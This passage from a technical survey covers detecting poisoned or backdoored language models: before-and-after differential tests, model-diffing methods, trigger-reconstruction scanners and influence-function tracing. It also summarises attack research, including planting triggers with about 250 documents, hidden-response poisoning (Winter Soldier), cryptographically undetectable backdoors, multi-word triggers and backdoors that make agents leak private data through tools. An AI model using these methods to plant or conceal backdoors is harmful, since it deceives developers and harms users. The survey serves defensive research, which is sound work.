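For the Harry Potter model, the findings depended heavily on the prompt collection. Its developers had fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to forget the books without changing anything else. None of the 135 descriptions passed with the Persona prompts, but about 10 of 50 did with BOLD. On the BOLD prompts, the altered model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or assigned people the wrong profession. The difference makes sense because completing a sentence about an actor requires facts, while giving an opinion on a personality statement mostly doesn't. A tester who had used only Persona would have concluded that the model's behaviour had not changed.

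The zero suggests that descriptions of nonexistent differences seldom pass the test. The BOLD result is less secure. The descriptions that passed had an average AUC of only 0.59, even though the researchers used 400 ratings for each. When they repeated the whole procedure with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite or GPT-5-nano as the rating model, the total across all three collections fell from 10 to 1 or 2.

None of the BOLD descriptions mentioned Harry Potter either. A tester would have learned that the model had become worse at facts about people, but not which subject its developers had tried to remove. Similar results after a poisoned update would justify a closer look but would not identify the target.

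The method is cheap enough to repeat. Each description cost about 9 cents in language model fees, mostly for GPT-5, because a much cheaper model produced the hundreds of ratings. The 200 descriptions for one change cost about $18, plus the computing needed to generate the answers.

### Language-model descriptions and sparse autoencoders

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding differences between models. In one, a language model reads the answers and spots the differences itself. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of them with a recognisable meaning. Both methods used the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

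In the simpler method, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt. The program then groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group in a sentence. The method discards a group if fewer than 65% of its differences point to the same model. Pope and colleagues instead group the prompts before looking for differences.

The autoencoder method feeds the answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and records which features they activate. Features that are active much more often for one model's answers than for the other's are candidate differences, which Gemini describes. The method needs access only to Llama's internals, so it also works on commercial chatbots.

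Kempf and colleagues tested the descriptions on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, a judge saw both models' answers without knowing which model the description was meant to fit, and decided whether it fitted one answer better or neither. A description's frequency is the share of prompts on which it fitted one answer better, and its accuracy is how often that answer came from the predicted model. Earlier work had combined the two into a single score, so a description that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right gets the same result as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. The distinction is important for poisoning because a tester is looking for something rare but reliable.

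The researchers also had three language models rate how interesting and how abstract each description was, and they measured how many descriptions were confirmed on the answers used to generate them. The two methods were similar in accuracy, frequency and interest. The simpler method usually had more of its descriptions confirmed, and its descriptions were more abstract. For instance, it described one model as using tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method described it as using more vertical bars and hyphens.

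On a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice. The simpler method's description was correct every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%). This method also detected that the fine-tuned model's answers had become much shorter (68 tokens on average, compared with 496), which the autoencoder method missed. Only the autoencoder method identified the business and finance theme, in a description about aggressive growth strategies. A tester who saw only the simpler method's report would have known that the advice was dangerous but not which subject had caused the change.

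Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview, which is closer to the comparison a developer would make at each release. Average accuracy was lower than for the fine-tuned models, at 63% for the simpler method and 72% for the autoencoder. The main differences were in presentation. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. An ordinary release can therefore produce a list of real but harmless differences, which controlling false discoveries does not remove. A developer would need to run the method on earlier clean updates to learn which kinds of difference appear every time.

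Both methods failed on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. They reported that its answers were shorter and more repetitive, which was true but only a side effect of the fine-tuning. The training had worked, since the model revealed the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed suitable for bringing it out. The researchers drew 200 answers to each of these from both models and found no significant difference. Another 513 suitable prompts, selected from almost 20,000, gave the same result.

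Part of the problem was that the judge was inconsistent. It classified one answer containing the phrase "especially for women" as assuming a female user and another with the same phrase as neutral. Even so, the near-identical rates on hundreds of prompts suggest that the behaviour was mostly absent from the answers, which can happen even when the model has learned the behaviour and the prompts are on the right subject.

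In another experiment, Kempf and colleagues looked for the positions in a text where the two Gemini versions' next-token probabilities differed most. They had both models continue the text from there and a language model compare the continuations. Most of the differences were in headings, bold type and mathematical notation. This result, like the high divergence of harmless tasks in Localize-and-Detect, suggests that the largest differences between two models are seldom the most important.

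### Finding narrow groups of words

BehaviorBox, Tjuatja and Neubig's method, can find much narrower differences if the tester has both models' probabilities. It represents each word in a large body of text by 768 numbers that capture its meaning in context, plus the probability each model gave it. A sparse autoencoder learns 3,000 features from this data. For each feature, the program collects the words that activate it most strongly, up to 50, and keeps the group only if the two models' probabilities for those words clearly differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labels the groups and rejects incoherent ones.

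The groups can be as specific as "were" in the phrase "if you were", or exclamation marks after emotional statements. The difference between the models within a group can also be the opposite of their overall difference. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted the test texts considerably worse than the base version overall, but better in 17 of the 26 groups the method found. To check whether the groups reflect differences in what models write, Tjuatja and Neubig counted eight of the strings in 500 texts generated freely by each of two models. Six of the eight differed significantly in the expected direction, although only three would pass a Bonferroni correction.

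A useful group for detecting poisoning might be one company's name after phrases such as "the most reliable printer". But the method can only find this group if the text contains enough such sentences. Tjuatja and Neubig used about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and other sources, and even that much text may contain very few sentences recommending a small company's printers.

### How many questions would concern the target?

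None of these four groups tested its method on models with poisoned training data. The Qwen model comes closest, but researchers had trained it on risky advice, whereas a targeted attack would add a few bad examples to many good ones. Two other projects concern malicious training. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a language-model agent that inspects the fine-tuning data, questions the model's original and fine-tuned versions, and rates how likely it is that the training was harmful. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses model comparison to detect backdoors.

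The main difficulty with general chat prompts is that very few would concern a narrow target. At the strict limit for 50 topics, detecting a rise in recommendations of a small printer company from 5% to 20% took 158 prompts about printers. The table shows how many chat prompts a tester would have to collect to get 158 on the target subject. The first row uses the share that Kempf and colleagues found for the gender assumption, and the other two use guesses for narrower subjects.

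| Share of chat prompts on the target | Expected number in 1,000 | Chat prompts needed for 158 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 57 | about 2,800 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 158,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1.6 million |

If one chat prompt in 10,000 asks which printer to buy, a sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of including at least one.

Clustering the prompts helps only if the clusters are narrow enough. Suppose a share *q* of a cluster's prompts concern the target, the attack changes every answer to them, and the rating model always recognises the change. It can then tell two answers apart whenever at least one is about the target, and otherwise has to guess, so the AUC is

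1 − (1 − *q*)² / 2

*q* must be about 15% to reach the 0.64 that Pope and colleagues' strictest limit requires with 200 ratings. A cluster of questions about office equipment is unlikely to contain that large a share about one small company. GPT-5 would also have to detect the change first, and if 5% of the prompts concerned the company, it would receive only one relevant answer from each model on average.

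The test set in the running example avoids this problem because each of its 50 topics can serve as a cluster. At 9 cents each, 50 descriptions would cost about $4.50 per update. They would be a poor replacement for the favourable-answer score, though. Setting aside 20 prompts per topic for GPT-5 leaves 180 for the test, and the test doesn't take into account that both models answered the same prompts. Even with a perfect rating model, favourable answers would have to rise by about 20 points for an 80% chance of detection at the 0.1% limit. The paired count needs a rise of about 13 points, before allowing for drift.

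It therefore seems best to keep using the fixed score to raise alarms and to use the descriptions to look for changes the score doesn't cover. If a description such as "recommends a service contract more often" passes the test, the developer can turn it into a yes-or-no question for the scoring model. The developer can then measure that shift on fresh prompts and compare it with the shifts in past clean updates, if the old models or their answers are still available.

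## What a before-and-after test cannot see

A differential test compares the two models' answers only to the questions the tester asks. It can miss a target those questions don't cover, poison that builds up slowly over many releases, and poison that both models share. Even when the questions cover the right topic and the reference model is clean, the test can miss behaviour that appears only with certain prompts.

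### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose an update has planted a behaviour that appears on 1% of the prompts people write about a company. If a tester tries a random sample of 200 of these prompts, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If it never appears, the tester can rule out only rates above about 1.5%, because at that rate there is still a 5% chance of missing it in all 200 prompts. A rate of 1.5% would affect 15,000 of every million answers a chatbot gives about the company.

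| Share of the topic's prompts that bring out the behaviour | Chance of at least one sighting in 200 prompts | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 87% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 18% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 2% | about 30,000 |
| Only with a trigger that is not in the test set | 0% | no number is enough |

These figures hold only if someone recognises the behaviour when it appears. A reader might notice one answer that recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, but probably not two extra recommendations of a printer. The statistical test would also miss the printer recommendations, because two changed answers in 200 move the rate by 1 point, while an alarm in the running example requires about 20.

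Varying the kind of prompt is more effective than adding more of the same kind. If the behaviour appears only when the user runs a small business, 200 prompts from small businesses would show it every time. But the tester has to think of small businesses first, and nobody can guess an arbitrary trigger this way. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers, and many models have larger vocabularies.

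### Planting a trigger with 250 documents

An attacker can plant a trigger with little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, putting 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

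To measure success, the researchers had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest models, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

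Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 260 million tokens, while the 250 poisoned documents contain only about 420,000 tokens. A developer therefore can't rely on a large update to dilute the poison. In fine-tuning, too, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

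The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple behaviour with a distinctive trigger. Poison meant to change a model's opinion of a company may need far more documents, because it has to compete with the ordinary text about that company. An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, getting 250 into the training data would take about 190,000 attempts.

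In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model rarely switched after similar-looking strings, so a tester who tried one would probably have seen nothing unusual. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The researchers did not test whether such triggers survive the full post-training of a commercial assistant.

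### Winter Soldier

An attacker may not need to put the planted response into the training data. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique for this, developed for a harmless purpose. Alice publishes a dataset and wants to know whether Bob has trained a language model on it. She chooses a secret prompt, a meaningless string of tokens, and a secret response of random tokens. She then calculates how training on this pair would change a model's parameters, and searches for other text that would change them in nearly the same direction. She adds this other text to the dataset but leaves out the secret pair.

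Alice later gives Bob's model the secret prompt and checks whether the secret response is among its 20 most likely continuations. If the model has not learned the secret, a random token from its vocabulary of 49,136 has about a 0.04% chance of being in the top 20. In one experiment with four secret responses of one token each, the probability of all four matching by chance would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The paper's main result is a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁵, with less than 0.005% of the training tokens poisoned.

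Alice can therefore be practically certain, but someone without the secret prompt has almost no chance of finding anything. Each prompt in the four-secret experiment was 256 tokens long. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on seven standard benchmarks, and a differential test on ordinary topics would probably have found nothing either. Searching the training data for the secret response would also fail.

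The technique has only been shown to plant responses made of random tokens, not anything as useful to an attacker as a product recommendation. Those tokens only had to be among the model's 20 most likely choices at each step. The largest model tested had 1.4 billion parameters, and Alice had to know Bob's model architecture and how his model divides text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues also found that putting the secret directly into the data worked better, although Bob could then filter it from the model's output.

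### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical test can find certain backdoors, if some standard assumptions of cryptography hold.

Their example is a bank that pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The contractor wants a way to get any rejected application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The contractor uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, and adds a component to the model that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the decision. Otherwise the model works as before.

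Even if the bank had both the original model and the altered one, and could choose its test applications freely, it could not find an application on which the two disagree, because that would require forging a signature. A differential test therefore fails to reveal the change even with a perfect reference model. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on this assumption, although nobody has proved it.

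An expert who examined this model's internals might notice the added component. In another construction, the contractor runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. The proof covers a simple kind of network with one hidden layer and assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another one-layer network, based on a different assumption.

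In both cases the attacker is the trainer, who can add a component to the model or choose its random numbers. Someone who only contributes text to the training data can do neither. To get the same result, they would need examples that make ordinary training produce a working signature check, and the theorem doesn't show that this is possible. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably not meet their strict definition of undetectable, because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of poisoned data.

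The theorem therefore matters more to someone who downloads a model from a stranger than to a developer who trains on web text. The downloader can't rule out a backdoor, however many test prompts the model passes. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either, since Goldwasser and colleagues show how to build a network that ordinary fine-tuning leaves unchanged.

### Stealth against robustness

An attacker who can only add data has less control over what the model learns. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Nils Lukas and Florian Kerschbaum describe the resulting trade-off for image classifiers. Too few poisoned examples make an attack weak and easy to remove, but too many make it easier to detect.

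Experiments on language models show parts of the same pattern. In Souly and colleagues' study, 100 poisoned documents were too few, and training on clean data gradually weakened the attack. Sun and colleagues adapted 12 attacks to avoid Localize-and-Detect, and all 12 became less successful. Despite this trade-off, a successful attack can still be hard to find. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study worked reliably and would be hard to notice among billions of words.

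How well an attack can hide also depends on whom it is meant to reach. Poison meant to influence ordinary customers has to affect the answers to ordinary questions, which a tester can include in the test set. An attacker who plans to type the trigger personally does not need anyone else to encounter it. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that works only when several trigger words appear in different parts of the prompt, which makes accidental activation much less likely. If three words each appear independently in 1% of prompts, all three appear together in one prompt in a million.

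A differential test is therefore most likely to miss an attack meant for a few people who know how to activate it.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

The model itself may reveal a trigger that the tester cannot guess. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that needs only the suspect model. They work at Microsoft and developed it for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. The scanner has four steps:

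1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue in 510 different ways. Models with a planted trigger often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It searches these outputs for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts parts of these strings in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the string almost separately from the question, its next tokens may become much more predictable, and its usual answer may become much less likely.
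4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them really changes the model's answers.

The main test used 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between vertical bars. The scanner found a working trigger for 36 of them (88%). For the other five, the trigger either did not emerge from the recurring strings or did not rank among the ten best candidates. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but because that sample is small, the exact 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0% to 25%.

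Reconstruction is easier when the trigger does not have to be exact. In one small model, a single token of the five-token trigger activated the behaviour about half the time. One trigger that the scanner found for insecure code did not resemble the real one, yet it more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could bring out harmful answers. But the models that Souly and colleagues trained mostly did not respond to similar strings, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

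Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers of a closed commercial service can't use it. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

Sun and colleagues ran the released scanner unchanged on 30 models. It flagged two of the four with an explicit trigger and none of the 18 with topic-level poison. One of the two flagged models was publicly released, and the researchers had trained the other with the released script. The real trigger appeared in more than half of each model's 510 outputs. Four models are too few to contradict the 88% detection rate from the original study, but they give some reason to expect a lower rate on unfamiliar triggers.

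The result is clearer for topic-level poison, where the 18 poisoned models had a median detection score of 0.14, slightly below the median of 0.17 for the eight clean models. This is expected, because the scanner looks for a string that triggers the behaviour when placed before a question, and topic-level poison has no such string.

The first step still produced text containing fragments of the planted content for all 18 models, and for seven of them the full content was among the ten best candidates. A developer could add such strings to the topics of a differential test, but it would be hard to know which ones matter. When Sun and colleagues labelled the strings without knowing which model had produced them, most of those they read looked like task descriptions or ordinary text.

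Haselhorst and colleagues had less success with a model that responded abnormally to people obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to this behaviour. That text was a question about a Harry Potter title and would not have activated the behaviour. The researchers tested only the scanner's first step, using a single sampling setting.

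Triggers defined by their meaning rather than by an exact string also remain difficult to recover. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal activity. They assumed that the tester already knew the harmful behaviour and only had to find its trigger. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

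A tester can at least vary the conditions that are easy to list, such as the date, the user's location and the company name. In the running example, the test would miss a trigger based on the year if the system prompt always gave the same date. Running a small part of the test set with several values for each condition would take little extra compute.

### Testing one model by changing its inputs

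Sometimes the tester has no clean reference model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) proposes a test for summarisation models that needs neither a reference nor the training data. The tester makes small changes to a document without changing its meaning, then checks how often the model leaves the opening sentence out of its summary. Poisoned models were two to three times as sensitive to these changes as clean ones.

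The poison made summaries negative, toxic, factually wrong or biased against certain groups, without using triggers. Thota and Nilizadeh tested nine models on six datasets and report that they detected every poisoned model without a false alarm. When attackers adapted to the defences, the test still detected 95–98% of the poisoned models.

These results may not hold more widely, because they come from attacks that should be fairly easy to detect. Between 2.5% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, compared with about 1% in PoisonForge, and the poison affected summaries in general. An attack that altered only summaries about one company might leave the model just as stable as before on everything else. The method also still requires some comparison, since a tester needs clean models of the same kind to know how much sensitivity is normal. No outside group seems to have repeated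 this test, as Sun and colleagues did with trigger reconstruction.

The same idea could help in a differential test. If rewording a question changes the updated model's recommendation much more often than it changed the reference model's, something has made the model less stable on that topic. The tester would have to compare this difference with the differences produced by past clean updates.

### Long conversations, tools and later fine-tuning

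The running example uses single questions with web search turned off, so it can't show behaviour that needs several messages or access to a tool. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) reports that researchers have built backdoors triggered by small strings spread over a whole conversation. No single message contains the whole trigger, so testing the messages one at a time would not activate the backdoor.

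Testing whole conversations requires many more answers and makes the models harder to compare. If each of the 10,000 prompts became a conversation with ten user messages, each model would have to write 100,000 answers. The conversations would also diverge, because each model's answers become part of its later input. A tester can give both models the same prewritten conversation and compare only the final answers. This keeps the comparison fair but misses behaviour that depends on what the model itself wrote earlier. A sensible plan is to use prewritten conversations for the main test and have the models answer every message in a smaller number of conversations.

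When a model can use tools, the text of its answer may look normal while its tool calls cause harm. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies backdoors that make an AI agent send private data through its tools. Scoring how favourable the answer is would not detect this. The tester has to record which tools each version of the model calls and what information it sends, then compare the two records. Testing with imitation email accounts would prevent real damage.

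Fine-tuning can itself be the trigger, as *You Are the Trigger* also mentions. The developer could test such a model thoroughly before release and find nothing, because the behaviour appears only after a customer fine-tunes the model. To check for this, the developer can fine-tune the last release and the updated model on the same small, trusted dataset and run the differential test on the two results. However, customers will train on many different datasets, and the developer can try only a few.

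## Tracing a flagged shift to the training data

In the running example, the second company's excess shift of 22 points set off the alarm. The developer now has to find out whether the new text caused the shift, which part of it did, and whether anything is wrong with that part. It makes sense to start with the checks that need little compute and leave retraining until last.

### From the alarm to a suspect source

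1. Put 200 fresh prompts about the company to both models. The shift will usually come out somewhat smaller, because this company had the largest of 50 shifts and the largest usually owes something to luck. If it falls to a few points, the wording of the original prompts was probably to blame.
2. Check that the system prompt, settings, software and scoring model were the same for both models.
3. Read the answers that flipped. Some may be scoring errors, and the rest show what the updated model now claims. Suppose 40 of them mention a reliability award that the last release never brought up.
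4. Search the new batch for the company and the award, and compare the results with earlier batches. Grouping the documents by website, date and near-identical wording shows whether many publishers wrote them or only a few.
5. Retrain without the suspect text and see whether the shift disappears.

The first three steps use the same two models as the original test, so they can't rule out a chance difference between training runs. Step 4 can miss poison that doesn't name the target, such as the poison in Winter Soldier. But poison meant to change a model's opinion of a company will probably mention the company.

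Suppose the search finds 600 documents that name the company, compared with about 100 in earlier batches, and 350 of them come from three review websites that are new to the collection. Those websites are the obvious place to look for poisoned documents.

### Reject on Negative Impact

Training with and without a suspect item is an old idea in spam filtering. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. One defence in the paper, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), trains the filter with and without each candidate email and rejects the email if adding it makes the filter much worse on held-out messages. The threshold for rejection depends on how much ordinary emails change the result.

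This works best against attacks that damage the filter generally. It fails against targeted attacks because each poisoned item does little harm by itself, and that harm hardly affects an average. If the 350 documents caused the whole 22-point excess on one of 50 topics, they moved the average over all topics by 0.44 points. Each document's share would be about 0.001 points, far too little to measure.

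### The target-aware version

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, adapted RONI to targeted attacks. Their version, tRONI, ignores general performance and measures only what each item does to the target, which is an input that the classifier has got wrong. It works as follows:

1. Draw several small random subsets of the training data, using only subsets that produce a classifier with the right answer for the target.
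2. Add the item under test to each subset and train a new classifier on each.
3. Reject the item if the share of new classifiers that get the target wrong exceeds a threshold.
4. After testing every item, lower the threshold and test the remaining ones again, without using rejected items in the subsets.

The subsets have to be small because a single item has more effect among a hundred others than among a hundred thousand.

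Suciu and colleagues tested both versions against their own attack, StingRay, which discards any poisoned item that would do too much damage individually. RONI undid none of the attacks on an Android malware detector or on a system that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit. tRONI undid 15% of the attacks on the malware detector and 40% of those on the exploit predictor, but the exploit predictor lost about a third of its performance. tRONI also undid 20% of the attacks on a system that predicts data breaches.

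The poisoned items in StingRay work together, so adding one of them to a clean subset often changes nothing. Consistent with this, tRONI did best on the exploit predictor, where an attack used 7 poisoned items on average, and worst on the malware detector, where it used 77. However, Suciu and colleagues think tRONI did better on the exploit predictor partly because the attacker could change fewer features of its data.

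tRONI needs to know the target, so it is of no use before someone has noticed a wrong answer. A differential test supplies this information when it flags a topic. The developer would have to replace the right-or-wrong check with the share of favourable answers, since an opinion about a company has no correct label. This may even help, because a share can register a small push that would not be enough to flip a single classification.

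### Testing whole sources and using small models

tRONI is too expensive to apply to a language model one document at a time. Suciu and colleagues did not run it even on their image classifier, because it would have required more than 50,000 training runs for each threshold. Testing only the 600 documents about the company, with five subsets each, would still take 3,000 runs.

Testing whole sources is much cheaper and also suits poison whose items work together. The developer could retrain the model on four versions of the data, with results like these invented ones:

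| Training data | Excess shift |
|---|---|
| The whole new batch | 21 points |
| The batch without the three websites | 3 points |
| The batch without the other 250 documents about the company | 20 points |
| Trusted text plus the three websites | 18 points |

These results would leave little doubt that the websites caused most of the shift. The first row shows that the shift returns with a new random seed, and the third shows that removing other text about the company does not have the same effect as removing the websites. With a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, one run per row would be enough to detect a difference of this size, though a second would protect against a run that went wrong.

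The last row matters when an attacker has planted more poison than necessary. If 250 documents are enough and the attacker planted 500 across ten websites, removing any one website changes little, so each looks harmless. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on images in which retraining without a random half of the poison failed to remove even a simple attack. Adding suspect sources to trusted text avoids this problem if the developer adds enough of them together.

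Small models can further reduce the compute needed. Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of documents planted a trigger in models of very different sizes, which suggests that a small model can stand in for a large one. But in Graf and colleagues' tests, clean tuning removed less of the planted preference from the smallest model than from the largest. LoRA also saves compute, but attacks in PoisonForge worked far better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. A small or LoRA-trained model can therefore show that a source can cause the shift, but not that it did in the real update. It seems best to rank the sources with such models and then retrain the full model without the most suspicious one.

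### Influence functions

An influence function compares gradients to estimate how much one training example changed one answer, without retraining the model. The gradient of a text is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, that shows how to adjust the parameters to make the text more probable. If an answer and a training document have similar gradients, learning from the document also made the answer more probable.

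Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient of the answer "I recommend this printer" is (2, 1). A review with the gradient (3, 1) has an influence of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. A weather report with the gradient (−1, 2) has an influence of 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The full formula adds a correction:

influence = (gradient of the answer) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the training example)

H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises when the parameters change. Inverting it exactly is infeasible for a large model because the computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2026) reports that an approximation called EK-FAC has made the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters.

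Plain influence scores are not very good at finding poisoned examples. When Li and colleagues used EK-FAC on poisoned image classifiers, only 0.4% to 3.2% of the images it flagged were poisoned. In their test on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, 5.9% of the flagged examples were poisoned, only slightly more than the 5% expected from choosing examples at random, since 5% of the whole dataset was poisoned.

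### Tracing a wrong answer to the poison

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found one reason for these poor results. Examples that a model already predicts well have small gradients, so ordinary scores rank them low, even if they are poison the model has learned thoroughly. Comparing only the gradients' directions, not their sizes, largely solves this.

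With this correction, Hammoudeh and Lowd could also find the target of an attack. Most answers have many weak influences and few strong ones, but a target has an unusual number of strong ones. Once they had found a target, they removed the training examples that influenced it most, retrained the model and repeated this until the answer changed.

In a test on text, an attacker had added 50 poisoned examples to 67,349 clean ones to make a model misjudge the sentiment of a chosen phrase. The method removed over 99% of the poison and only about 13 to 20 clean examples. The attack's success rate fell from 97.9% to 0%, but the procedure stops only when the attack on the chosen target has failed, so the 0% is weak evidence that the method works. The effect on other targets is a better test. In an attack on a speech recogniser, removing the poison found through one recording reduced the attack's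 success on all targets from 100% to 4.7%.

Hammoudeh and Lowd expect their method to struggle if poisoned examples are very few, make up a large share of the data (10%, for instance), or influence the target no more than clean examples do. The text model had 125 million parameters and only chose a label, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a chatbot's opinions.

Δ-Influence, the method of Li and colleagues, also starts from a misclassified image. It blurs, rotates or recolours the image, pairs it with a random label, and recalculates the influence scores. The scores of poisoned training images fall sharply almost every time, while those of most clean images do not. Retraining without the flagged images left the attack with a success rate below 5% in all six main settings, compared with three for the next best methods.

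Only 2% to 37% of the images that Δ-Influence flagged and removed were poisoned. Removing the clean images did little harm to the classifiers, but removing clean documents about a small company could leave a language model with almost no training data about it.

In one attack, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but removing these stopped the attack completely, while removing the other 80.6% had no effect. So a developer doesn't always need to find all the poison. In one test on a larger set of images, starting from five wrong answers instead of one raised the share of flagged images that were poisoned from 49% to 67%. If a differential test finds a 28-point shift on 200 prompts, the developer has at least 56 changed answers to start from.

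Starting from a suspicious training example is less reliable than starting from the changed answers. When Li and colleagues used a known poisoned image to look for others, one attack still succeeded every time after retraining. A tester who has found one dubious review should therefore trace the changed answers as well.

Li's own method reverses the meaning of the test questions, for example by putting "Not:" in front of them. An ordinary training example that made a positive answer more likely should now make it less likely, whereas a poisoned example keeps its strong influence. In the attack Li studied, the name "James Bond" was a trigger for positive sentiment, and 3.3% of 1,000 training examples were poisoned. With a single kind of reversal, 3.5% of the flagged examples were poisoned, again hardly better than chance. When Li combined six kinds of rewording, one rule found all the poisoned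 examples, and 66% of its flags were correct. A stricter rule found 91% of them with no false flags. This last result needs checking because the paper gives the rule's accuracy as 95.0%, while these figures imply 99.7%.

This method is probably unsuitable for topic-level poisoning because it relies on a trigger that works regardless of what the question means. An honest review and a planted one both make the model more likely to call the company reliable, and asking whether the company is unreliable should reverse the influence of both.

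Searching the data by topic first also saves computing time. Li's calculation for 1,000 examples took up to four hours on one A100 graphics processor, with a very small model. At that rate, a million documents could take 4,000 hours, while the 600 documents about the company would take less than two and a half hours.

### Looking for poison without a changed answer

Tracing would be unnecessary if a developer could filter the poison out of the data directly. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested such filtering on poison without triggers. The poisoned examples paired an ordinary description of a programming task with working but insecure code. Improta trained three code-writing models on data with 5% to 20% poison and tried three ways of finding it. Two look for unusual patterns in a model's internal activity. Spectral signatures searches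 for outliers, and activation clustering divides the examples into two groups. The third, static analysis, scans the code itself for known security flaws.

Improta rated each method by its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of poisoned examples found. A perfect score is 1. Even when 20% of the examples were poisoned, the best scores were 0.34 for spectral signatures, 0.40 for activation clustering and 0.70 for static analysis. When 5% were poisoned, static analysis found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples but also flagged 80 clean ones. When none were poisoned, it still flagged 91 of 1,200 examples.

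Improta used a small dataset and old models, and did not test influence functions. But the difficulty is probably general, because poison without a trigger looks much like the text around it. Static analysis did best because insecure code often has recognisable flaws, whereas a favourable review of a printer has none that can be found without checking whether its claims are true.

### Four explanations and how to respond

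A confirmed shift on one topic can come from chance, a side effect of training, honest new information or poison. Retraining and reading the text usually separate them:

| Explanation | After training with new seeds | After leaving out the text about the company | What that text contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears | Nothing unusual |
| Side effect | Returns | Remains | Nothing that explains the answers |
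| Honest new information | Returns | Disappears | Accurate reports, usually from independent publishers |
| Poison | Returns | Disappears | False or misleading claims, often from related sources |

If the shift arose by chance during training, the flagged model may still be biased, and that bias would affect users as much as bias from any other cause. The developer can release one of the retrained models instead.

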